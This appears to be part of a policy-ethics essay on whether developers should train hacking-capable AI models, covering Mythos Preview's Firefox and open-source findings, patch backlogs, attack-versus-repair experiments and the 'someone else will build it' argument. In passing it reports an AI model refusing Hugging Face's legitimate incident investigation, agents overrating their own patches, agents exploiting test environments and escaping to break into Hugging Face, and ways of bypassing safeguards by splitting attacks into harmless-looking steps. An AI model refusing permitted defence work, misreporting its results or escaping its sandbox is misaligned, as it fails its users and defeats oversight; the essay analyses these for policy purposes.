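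One objection is that criminals may not want agents, which can be unreliable and easy to notice. Zhuo and colleagues reply that criminals adopted phishing kits, ready-made tools for stealing passwords, while the kits still worked badly, and that an agent can cut an attacker's costs without replacing the attacker. Another objection is that AI progress might stall. Zhuo and colleagues answer that existing models already strain defences, and that planning on a stall would be risky.

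Events have partly proved them right. Happe and colleagues report that July 2026 brought the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. In another case, someone used a freely available agent framework to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. But such attacks have not happened at scale. The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks people exaggerate the danger. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he observes that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming how they work. He wrote that on 1 July, before the Hugging Face breach, but in the autumn the NCSC found more attacks but not new kinds of attack, which is closer to his description than to a catastrophe. It seems safe to accept that attackers will use agents, but not that they will do so on the scale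 of the worst forecasts.

### Whether safeguards would stop the attacks

The paper describes a way around each available safeguard. Attackers can train away a model's refusals, and they can get past filters for harmful requests by splitting an attack into steps that look harmless. A company can restrict access to its own model, but someone may leak the model, copy it or build another. Anthropic conceded part of this in May 2026, when it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview.

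Zhuo and colleagues show that safeguards can fail, but a safeguard can still be useful even if determined attackers get round it. Jaya Baloo, chief operating and information security officer at the security company Aisle, opposes tight restrictions but fairly describes the case for them in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She says the worry is less about government hackers, who are already skilled, than about the many people who would become capable of sophisticated attacks. Restrictions can slow the spread of this ability and make it harder to acquire, which gains time.

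The premise that restrictions on a model eventually fail because models leak also creates a problem for the rest of Zhuo and colleagues' argument. An offensive model that its developer keeps for defence may leak too, which makes it harder to trust the confinement that is supposed to make the training acceptable. They could reply that a developer can guard one copy on an isolated network far better than a product with millions of users. That is probably true, but their argument then depends on the developer's security, and they admit that keeping such abilities in responsible hands is a significant challenge.

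### Whether defenders need an attacker of their own

Security teams have long hired people to attack their systems, and Zhuo and colleagues want to use AI in the same way. They say existing defensive tools look for flaws but are poor at predicting how an attacker would use them. Large organisations need those predictions because they have more flaws than they can fix at once. A company that knows of 5,000 flaws and can fix 200 this month can find out which ones would let an intruder reach the payroll by having an agent try to get there.

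But many break-ins exploit failures that can be found without an advanced model. Saxe lists administrator pages open to the internet, logins without multi-factor authentication, old software with known flaws and staff accounts with too much access. He says fixing these is the main task for AI in defence. Anthropic's own advice to people who run networks includes similar measures, which it says improve security even if a particular patch arrives late. A hospital could do much of this work with the models it already has or without any model.

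Offensive ability helps defenders, and the question is how much a more capable model adds to what they can already do. The best evidence that it can add a lot comes from Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, which could rarely exploit the flaws it found. Mythos Preview was also better at reading code, so the comparison doesn't show that skill at exploitation made the difference, and nobody has published a test that separates the two skills.

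### Confining the agent and keeping the benefit

Zhuo and colleagues propose three measures to reserve the ability for defenders. Developers would test each version of an offensive model and decide where it may run based on its measured skill. They would keep the model in audited practice networks, cut off from the internet, with logs that nobody can secretly alter. They would also use its discoveries to produce patches, tests and defensive agents that they could release safely.

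The incidents described in the previous section show how badly developers can fail at the isolation. The paper had warned that agents sometimes exploit flaws in a test environment instead of solving the task, months before OpenAI's agents did so. In fairness to the paper, the environments of 2026 were not the kind it had called for.

More fundamentally, isolation also limits what defenders learn. A developer can copy a browser's source code into a sealed environment and search it there without touching anybody's computer. It can't copy a hospital's network in the same way, because the network has years of odd settings and forgotten machines that nobody has written down. Someone would have to build a replica, and AISI needed five months to build one realistic range. The confinement that Zhuo and colleagues want therefore works much better for finding software flaws than for testing particular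 organisations.

The best-known benefits so far came from Project Glasswing, whose partners used Mythos Preview on their own systems, a looser arrangement than keeping the model sealed. The project's results are evidence that a hacking model can help defenders, but a sealed one might not help as much.

### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Until recently, fixing that many would have taken about two years, according to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two*. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that AI found 271 of the flaws, and that 180 of those were serious enough that an attacker might exploit them when someone merely visited a malicious page. The other 152 fixes were still seven times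 the usual monthly number, so Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the 271, does not account for the whole increase. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Mozilla is close to the ideal case because it has a paid security team, controls the code, and can send new versions straight to its users. Even so, fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if attackers would have used that flaw. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) warns that the two sides may find largely different flaws, in which case defenders could search more than attackers and still leave them plenty to use. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that a strong model could find, and the program's developers fix 300. If an attacker finds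 five of the 1,000 at random, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. That is too pessimistic if attackers use similar models, which would tend to find the same flaws, but it shows why a program can still be easy to attack after many repairs.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. These reports deserve some caution because they come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and from partners with early access to it, although the Firefox fixes are public.

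### How much of it anyone has fixed

Anthropic has separately used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. These results give a better idea of what happens when the code's owner isn't a rich company. Openwall (2026) preserves the figures Anthropic published in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November, the latest available.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
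|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still open tripled because reports arrived much faster than repairs. The reports came from a pool of 37,966 candidate flaws that the models had flagged. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic says that this human checking limits how fast it can report flaws, and that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report some flaws it has confirmed.

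Other published figures look worse because they use a different total. Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had received reports of 9.8% of the findings and fixed 0.8%. Both percentages are shares of everything the models flagged, including candidates that no person had examined. They are a fair measure of the whole effort's progress, but they don't mean that maintainers ignored 99% of the reports they received.

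Even the 88% without a known patch in November probably overstates the problem. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without independent checking, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers had little time to act on them. In one respect the figure understates the problem, because a flaw counts as patched once a maintainer releases a repair, whether or not anybody has installed it.

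The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May figures. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it strange that almost none of the dangerous flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have updated would help attackers. On its November page, it partly addresses his objection by naming many flaws that are now public and publishing a digital fingerprint of each remaining finding. Outsiders can later use the fingerprints to check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account, but the fingerprints can't show whether the undisclosed flaws are as serious as Anthropic believes.

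### The burden on maintainers

Reports written by AI were already a problem for the volunteers who receive these reports before Mythos Preview. Happe and colleagues describe what happened to cURL, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. About 15% of the security reports the project received used to be valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5% while the number of reports reached a record, because people were submitting plausible nonsense written by AI. Filters and submission forms didn't help, so in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

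AI reports then went from unwanted "slop" to very good within a few months, according to Mozilla's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Better reports help maintainers but also give them more work, because they have to act on a good report and can throw away a bad one. cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said that his team now spent several hours a day on good reports, and according to Baloo the project later announced a month without reviewing any to get back to development. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

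The extra work also gives attackers an opening. Happe and colleagues point out that an overworked maintainer may accept a repair that looks helpful but secretly adds a new flaw. In research they cite, such an attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks caught only around 62% of the attempts.

A developer that counts the flaws its model finds as a public benefit should also count the unpaid hours other people spend fixing them. Anthropic has paid for some of this work through outside reviewers and support for an open-source security foundation. But its initial Glasswing package put 25 times as much money into credits for using the model as into open-source security. Partners can use the credits to fix flaws as well as find them, but the proportions look odd now that finding flaws is the easy part.

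Companies that own their code have moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product using Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Opus 4.7 is much less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, and it was already on general sale. The comparison is rough because the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that who does the repairs can matter more than how good the model is at hacking.

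### An experiment on attack and repair

AI could relieve the maintainers by writing the repairs, as Zhuo and colleagues hope their defensive agents will. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested how well current models do this. A model may have seen the answers to published flaws during training, so they built five test environments from material that wasn't public. Four used flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately and that nobody had yet patched, and they constructed the fifth.

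Each AI system had up to three hours to attack a flaw or repair it. Fixed tests, not another AI model, scored each attempt from 0 to 1. A repair also had to keep the program working. The main comparison covers seven systems and 68 matched pairs of attack and repair scores.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 |
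| D0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. The two tasks have different standards of success, so scores of 0.50 for repair and 0.33 for attack don't show that defenders are 50% better. The researchers also chose software they knew well, so the five cases don't represent software in general. Still, repair almost always failed in three environments, which makes it hard to assume that any model able to attack a flaw can also fix it.

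The researchers ran a larger comparison on 209 memory flaws that were already public. GPT-5.3-Codex successfully attacked 161 of them and repaired 175. The newer GPT-5.5, using the same tools, attacked 201 and repaired 178, a gain of 40 attacks and three repairs. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and an attack only had to trigger the flaw's visible effects, which is much easier than taking over a machine. Still, the result gives developers reason to doubt that their next model will help both sides equally.

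They also checked whether repairs lasted. After a defender had blocked the original exploit, at least one other exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. Some of these intervals came before the defender had finished its work. In a separate series of contests, the defender changed the code in 117 rounds and the attacker won 115 of them. But the attacker also won if the repair broke the program, and the rounds weren't independent because the same agents continued from one to the next. All the attacks were part of the experiment, and none touched a live system.

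The agents also often overrated their own repairs. Of the 12 repairs they described as complete on flaws that weren't public, nine scored below full marks, so a maintainer who receives a patch from such an agent still has to check it.

The experiment also gives Zhuo and colleagues some support. Heldt and colleagues discovered that the repairs were weak by attacking them again, and a defender without an offensive agent would have accepted many of them as finished. This supports using attacking agents to test defences, but it casts doubt on the hope that the agents' discoveries will readily turn into reliable defensive tools.

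### Who gains first

Happe and colleagues judge that AI hacking agents favour attackers in the short term. Attackers no longer need training that once took years, while defenders struggle to keep up with patches and intrusions. The researchers think that in the long run the same agents may provide security testing to organisations that could never afford it. Their view is a well-informed expectation based on reasoning about costs and on cases like cURL's, not on a count of attacks.

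Saxe disagrees. He argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. In his view, skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain from AI than defenders do. He also expects attackers to avoid monitored commercial models. He concludes that companies should offer their best security models widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

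His point about skilled teams is sound, but it leaves out the unskilled people who would become dangerous for the first time. And defenders control their software only if they have time to maintain it.

Like Happe and colleagues, Baloo thinks current momentum favours attackers and that defenders should gain more in the end. But she wants wide access, because she believes restrictions delay defenders more than attackers, as she says export controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Defenders have to worry about budgets and procurement rules, and the smallest organisations have the most to gain from a tool that makes up for missing staff. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July. After the OpenAI agents broke in, it wanted to use a Claude Opus model to investigate, but the model's safeguards made it refuse, so the company turned to an open-weight model.

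The main disagreement between Baloo and those who favour tighter limits is therefore whether a restriction slows attackers or defenders more. Saxe adds that open-weight models are only a few months behind, which makes restrictions look even less useful. Neither Baloo nor Saxe offers measurements. The Hugging Face case shows that a restriction can hurt a defender at a critical moment, but nobody can see the attacks that the same restriction prevented.

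*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives reason to doubt that either side of this argument is entirely right. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders can watch their own networks and decide how to build them. He found that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. The balance also depends on whether we measure money, damage or political pressure, and on whether the defender is a large bank or a small town's waterworks.

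The review predates Mythos Preview, and Lohn calls its assessments preliminary, but one observation has held up well. He wrote that defenders had historically spent much longer installing patches than developing them, because an update can interrupt a service or break another program. A hospital, for example, can't restart a scanner during an examination. AI might therefore help more by testing updates than by writing them faster. Lohn also warned that defenders could struggle if AI found many hard-to-patch flaws, such as those in hardware.

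### What a head start is worth

A simple model shows when a head start like Glasswing's is useful. Suppose defenders learn of 1,000 flaws on the same day and repair them at a constant rate, so that the share still unpatched after *t* months is

**Share unpatched = exp(−*t*/*T*)**

where *T* is the average time, in months, that a flaw takes to get its patch. The numbers here are illustrative. If attackers get a comparable model after four months, the flaws still open to them are:

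| Average time to patch (*T*) | Still unpatched after 4 months |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 264 of 1,000 |
| 12 months | 717 of 1,000 |

With quick patching, defenders close nearly three-quarters of the flaws before attackers can find them. With slow patching, they close just over a quarter, and would need a 16-month head start to reduce the number left open to 264. Only the ratio of *t* to *T* matters in this formula, so halving the time to patch has the same effect as doubling the head start. A developer that wants to protect people could therefore get the same result by funding maintainers as by keeping a longer head start.

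Anthropic's figures allow only a rough estimate of *T*. Between May and November, an average of about 3,000 reported flaws were open at any time, and maintainers patched about 100 a month. At that rate a flaw would wait around 30 months, and 875 of 1,000 would still be open after a four-month head start. This estimate is too pessimistic because some flaws are repaired silently and some reports are mistaken. Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but most of the ones it had reported were still open then, so that average presumably covers only flaws already fixed. For Firefox, *T* may be only weeks.

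The formula doesn't account for people's tendency to fix the easy flaws first, which slows later progress, or for the new flaws programmers keep adding. In SC Media's *Why Anthropic was right to form Project Glasswing*, the threat researcher Aaron Beardslee argues that early access for chosen teams won't reduce the harm from a later leak or full release, because new software will bring new flaws. If 50 appear each month and *T* is 12, the number of open flaws will settle at 50 × 12, or 600, however long the head start was. The lasting benefit has to come from adding fewer flaws, which AI can help with if programmers use it to check code before they release it. This is the best reason to expect defenders to gain in the long run, and it doesn't depend on a head start.

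### What follows for the training decision

A model that can find software flaws improves security only when people use it and fix the flaws it finds. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) makes the general point that whether an AI system mostly helps attack or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. Restricting access reduces misuse but also limits defensive use. The risks described in the previous section begin during training, while the defensive benefits come later and require someone to have access to the model, even if only the developer's own staff use it to search open-source code.

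A developer therefore can't use the needs of defenders to justify training a model that defenders will never use. It needs another justification if it plans to keep the model for automating its own research, or expects to make it refuse most security work. The only partial exception is the model's value as a warning. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many organisations to check their code with models already on sale, and tests of a powerful model can alert governments even if no defender uses it. But somebody still has to run the model to produce the warning, and one demonstration doesn't justify training a series of ever stronger models.

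The developer also has to estimate the benefit before the model exists. When Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, it couldn't know that Mozilla would fix 271 flaws with it. That success can't have been Anthropic's reason for starting, though it may have had good grounds to expect a similar result. Developers that started later training runs could cite the Firefox result, and they should also have cited the open-source result, since it comes from the same model.

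A developer can't be sure in advance how many flaws its next model will find, but it can look up how long maintainers took to patch the flaws that the last one found. This figure can change the decision. In the earlier invented example, a model that only defenders used was worth +10. Suppose that value assumed patching takes three months, so that 736 of 1,000 flaws are closed within a four-month head start. If patching takes 12 months, only 283 are closed, and if the benefit shrinks in proportion, the same model is worth less than +4. After subtracting the harm of 2 from development, the value of the best possible course falls from +8 to just under +2.

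The benefit to defenders should be measured against what they could achieve without the new model. In November 2026, outside firms had yet to review more than 31,000 of the candidate flaws that Anthropic's existing models had flagged. A developer that wants to train a stronger model so that defenders can find more flaws has to explain who will deal with them. One possible answer is that a model better at exploitation could show which candidates are dangerous and save maintainers from working through the rest. That would be the kind of help Zhuo and colleagues have in mind, but the developer should have evidence for it, perhaps from trying the same task with its existing model.

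The help also reaches some defenders more than others. The small clinic from the previous section gains when Firefox updates itself, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. The clinic gains much less when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in its own private systems, and nothing from a patch for a device that nobody at the clinic knows how to update. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* predicts that defenders with few resources will see limited benefits in the short term. If they still bear the risk of training, a large total benefit doesn't meet Hansson's condition that the arrangement should work to the advantage of each person exposed.

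The case for a head start also assumes that attackers will get a comparable model from somewhere. If nobody else were going to build one, a developer could protect the clinic from AI attackers of that strength by not training the model.

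## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Developers usually argue that someone else will build such a model anyway, so one company's refusal protects nobody. People use this claim to make three different arguments, which depend on different facts.

| Argument | Claim | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | If this developer holds back, a rival will train an equally dangerous model | The rival arrives at about the same time, causes as much harm, and gets no help from this developer's work |
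| Careful developer | A careful developer should get there before a careless one | The developer really is more careful, uses its lead to reduce later harm, and doesn't bring careless rivals closer |
| State rivalry | A state can't let its adversaries be the only ones with such models | Having the model protects the state's people, and adversaries don't quickly acquire the same ability from it |

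Zhuo and colleagues' claim that AI-driven attacks are inevitable seems to support all three, but it doesn't settle how soon the attacks will come, which is much of the dispute.

### What a delay is worth

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover begins "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the research is bad but says, correctly, that someone equally competent would otherwise do it. Glover points out that a hired assassin could say the same. If this excuse is valid, almost anything is permissible as long as someone else is willing to do it.

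Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they have no complaint about the scientist if the results really would be the same either way. With AI models they usually wouldn't be, because rivals need time to catch up. The rivals' progress limits the harm that the developer adds, but only the benefit to defenders can justify adding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capability causes 2 units of harm a month once anyone has it, and that the nearest rival is five months behind. Training now then adds 10 units of harm. If defenders do 3 units of good a month with the model during those five months, training comes out 5 units ahead, but if they do only 1 unit a month, it comes out 5 units behind.

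Non-consequentialists can object to training such a model even if a rival would build one a day later. A burglar isn't excused because another burglar was about to rob the same house, since the householder's complaint is about what the first one did. The excuse is especially weak for harm a model causes during development. If OpenAI had not trained its research model, another company's agents might have broken into someone's servers, but probably not into Hugging Face's in July 2026.

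### How far behind the rivals are

Open-weight models matter most here, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them after publication. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

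AISI gets these figures by finding the earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on a set of 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step mock company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and few mock networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

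The July estimate did not cover how soon open models would match the big jump in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the strongest American models averaged 76%. They gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after AISI reported the first model to complete it. A rival's model can therefore be about three months behind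 in what it can do occasionally and much further behind in what it can do reliably.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws. Nobody had independently verified these results when The Standard published *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* in August. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in October and found it close to the older Mythos Preview at writing exploits, with safeguards that were easy to bypass. Anthropic has no obvious reason to flatter a competitor's model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

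So the five months in the example is realistic for an open-weight rival. But the same lag now means a bigger difference in ability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 8 months, as AISI estimated in late 2025, a model six months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 times as long. At the later estimate of 4.7 months, that rises to 2.4 times. The leaders have also kept improving. AISI reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest range, which no open-weight model is known to have done. If Haigh's forecast for 2027 is right, open-weight models will match Astra between about 4 and 16 months after OpenAI began releasing it.

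The harm per month is much harder to estimate than the lag. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued in early autumn that little had changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By 30 October, so many critical vulnerabilities had come to light that people were calling the month "Black October", and Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. On the same day, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

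If Lambert's original view is right, a developer that holds back prevents little harm. But then a head start for defenders would also prevent little harm, so the developer would lose its main reason for going first.

### Two developers with the same excuse

The no-difference argument is most plausible for a leading American company, because its nearest rival is another American company. AISI recorded the April jump in two models from different developers, so Anthropic holding back might have delayed it by only weeks.

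Suppose developer A trains the capability now, developer B does so half a month later, and an open-weight rival does so in month 5. Harm again occurs at an invented rate of 2 units a month once anyone has the capability.

| Who holds back | Capability first exists | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 0 | 0 |
| Only A | Month 0.5 | 1 |
| Only B | Month 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Month 5 | 10 |

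Each company can truthfully say that holding back alone would prevent almost no harm. Yet together the companies bring forward 10 units of harm, and the amounts each could have prevented alone add up to only one unit.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), considers two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone harms nobody. To avoid blaming uninvolved people, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the table, that group is A and B, so a company that first trains such a model in month 7 bears no responsibility for these 10 units.

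Parfit's principle explains why both companies are to blame, but it is less help to A in deciding what to do. If A is sure that B will go ahead, holding back prevents 1 unit of harm, and the loss to defenders may be greater. A consequentialist would then probably tell A to train unless it could get B to stop as well. She would also tell A to try, since an agreement would prevent ten times as much harm as holding back alone. A developer that uses the no-difference argument but doesn't seek an agreement has left out the option its own argument supports.

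### Whether leaders bring their rivals closer

AISI measured the lag when the leaders went first. A developer considering holding back needs to know when its rivals would reach the same capability if it did, which could be later. If the rival in the first example is five months behind only because it learns from the leader, and would need eight months on its own, then training now adds 16 units of harm instead of 10.

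Rivals can learn from a leading model by training on its outputs, a practice called distillation. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 this way on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder uses this allegation to explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied outputs would have contained very few examples of advanced hacking. If this explanation is right, leading developers help their rivals catch up in general ability, but restricting access keeps some hacking skill from them.

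The published lags are consistent with this. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its index of general ability, compared with Barry's 6 to 7 months for hacking. The lags would also be consistent with Chinese companies having put less effort into hacking.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence that a company can make up the difference quickly once it tries. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, and that the newer one practised on a wider range of tasks, which also took longer to complete. GLM-5.2 had scored 24% on ExploitBench in the government tests, and Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Different people ran the two tests, so the comparison is rough.

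Leading developers may also give others a target. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's policy of restricting Mythos to vetted organisations. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the founder of another Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, called its bug-finding system "China's version of Mythos". Marketing is poor evidence of motive, though, and both companies might have built the same systems without Anthropic's announcement, because programming ability sells well and hacking ability tends to follow from it. Leading developers probably do shorten the time others take to catch up, but nobody has measured by how much.

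### George the chemist and the careful developer

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism. George is an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health. A colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will advance the research faster. Utilitarianism seems to require George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would advance more slowly.

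Williams objected that this answer makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and that it treats the convictions around which he has built his life as just one more preference to add to the total. This is the best non-consequentialist reply to the careful-developer argument, since a developer isn't obliged to build a model just because someone else would build it less carefully.

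The reply suits a person better than a company. A company has no life built around its convictions, but its engineers do, and one of them could refuse to train a hacking model for George's reasons. Some people will also find George a little self-indulgent if his refusal leads to more deaths. His refusal is harder to defend the more harm the keener man would do.

A simpler consequentialist objection is that George's case differs from the developer's. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the keener man out by taking it, but a careful AI developer doesn't stop others from training their own models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, and OpenAI and Z.ai also trained models. Going first can reduce the total harm only if the developer makes good use of the time before others train theirs.

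For this argument to hold, the developer must also be as careful as it believes it is. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe, who used to run tests of hacking ability at Meta, said that training and testing teams work under enormous time pressure and are very aware of how their laboratory compares with others. He compared the security of training runs to that of a graduate students' computer laboratory, and thought this culture was why agents had escaped from several companies' tests. He was drawing on his experience at Meta and on knowing people elsewhere, not on first-hand knowledge of the OpenAI incident. But if he is right, trying to be first makes a developer less careful, which undermines the reason for wanting it to be first.

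There is also a statistical reason for doubt. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do good. The step happens if any one of them takes it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person. If a training run would do more harm than good, and each of five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

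If others are going to build the model eventually, the unilateralist's curse affects when that happens more than whether it does. The developer most confident in its own safeguards will tend to set the date. One remedy that Bostrom and his colleagues propose is to ask what it would mean if yours were the deciding vote. A developer should suspect that it has overlooked something if it is ahead because other capable companies held back, but a lead that comes from having more computers is no reason for that suspicion.

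### A game with one laboratory

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models what a developer can do with a head start. In its game, a laboratory has a new model and decides when attackers get it. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on which model the player has. If that probability is *p*, the step takes 1/*p* weeks on average, and the average time for a series of steps is the sum of their averages.

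The paper is about release, but it includes an embargo that leaves both sides with the older model, which is also what would happen if nobody trained the new one. Its estimated probabilities for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give these averages for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's time to a working exploit | Defender's time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
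| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Attackers are about a week and a half ahead when nobody has the new model and three weeks ahead when everyone does. Training the model therefore leaves defenders worse off if it only means that everyone gets it sooner. But if a rival will publish such a model in five months regardless, going first gives defenders five months in which they are ahead of attackers by a week and a half. This is the best quantitative support for the careful-developer argument.

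Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best period of exclusive access for defenders in this case is 24 weeks. A developer seven months ahead of a rival could give defenders the full period, but a four-month lead would cut it short by about seven weeks.

The game supports this argument only on favourable assumptions. It has no rival laboratory that could learn from the leader, nobody can steal the model, and training it harms no one. Its probabilities are estimates that GPT-5.1, playing five security experts, made from benchmark results. When the researchers varied these estimates within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement, giving defenders early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials for each new model. The result therefore doesn't depend on exact probabilities, but varying them can't test the effect of what the game leaves out.

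### Rival states

Governments and their suppliers make a different argument. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch". Booz Allen, an American government contractor, has a commercial interest in such work, but the threat it describes is real. The paper cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country in August.

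A state isn't necessarily safer with a hacking model of its own just because an adversary has one. A hacking model in Washington can't stop a Chinese one from breaking into a hospital in Ohio the way a tank can stop another tank. It can still help defenders find flaws and spies learn an enemy's plans, and the threat of retaliation may deter an attack if the victim can identify the attacker. Only finding flaws directly protects the hospital, and only if someone fixes them. Booz Allen lists three measures under overmatch: faster defence, deadlines for critical infrastructure to be ready and continuous measurement of other countries' models. A government could make a good start on all three without a more powerful hacking model.

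The best consequentialist reply is that the lead doesn't last. If Chinese open-weight models match American ones within 4 to 7 months, each American advance gives the United States a few months of superiority and then leaves both countries facing stronger attackers. Saxe expects states to adapt open-weight models like GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons, so an adversary may not need a leading laboratory of its own.

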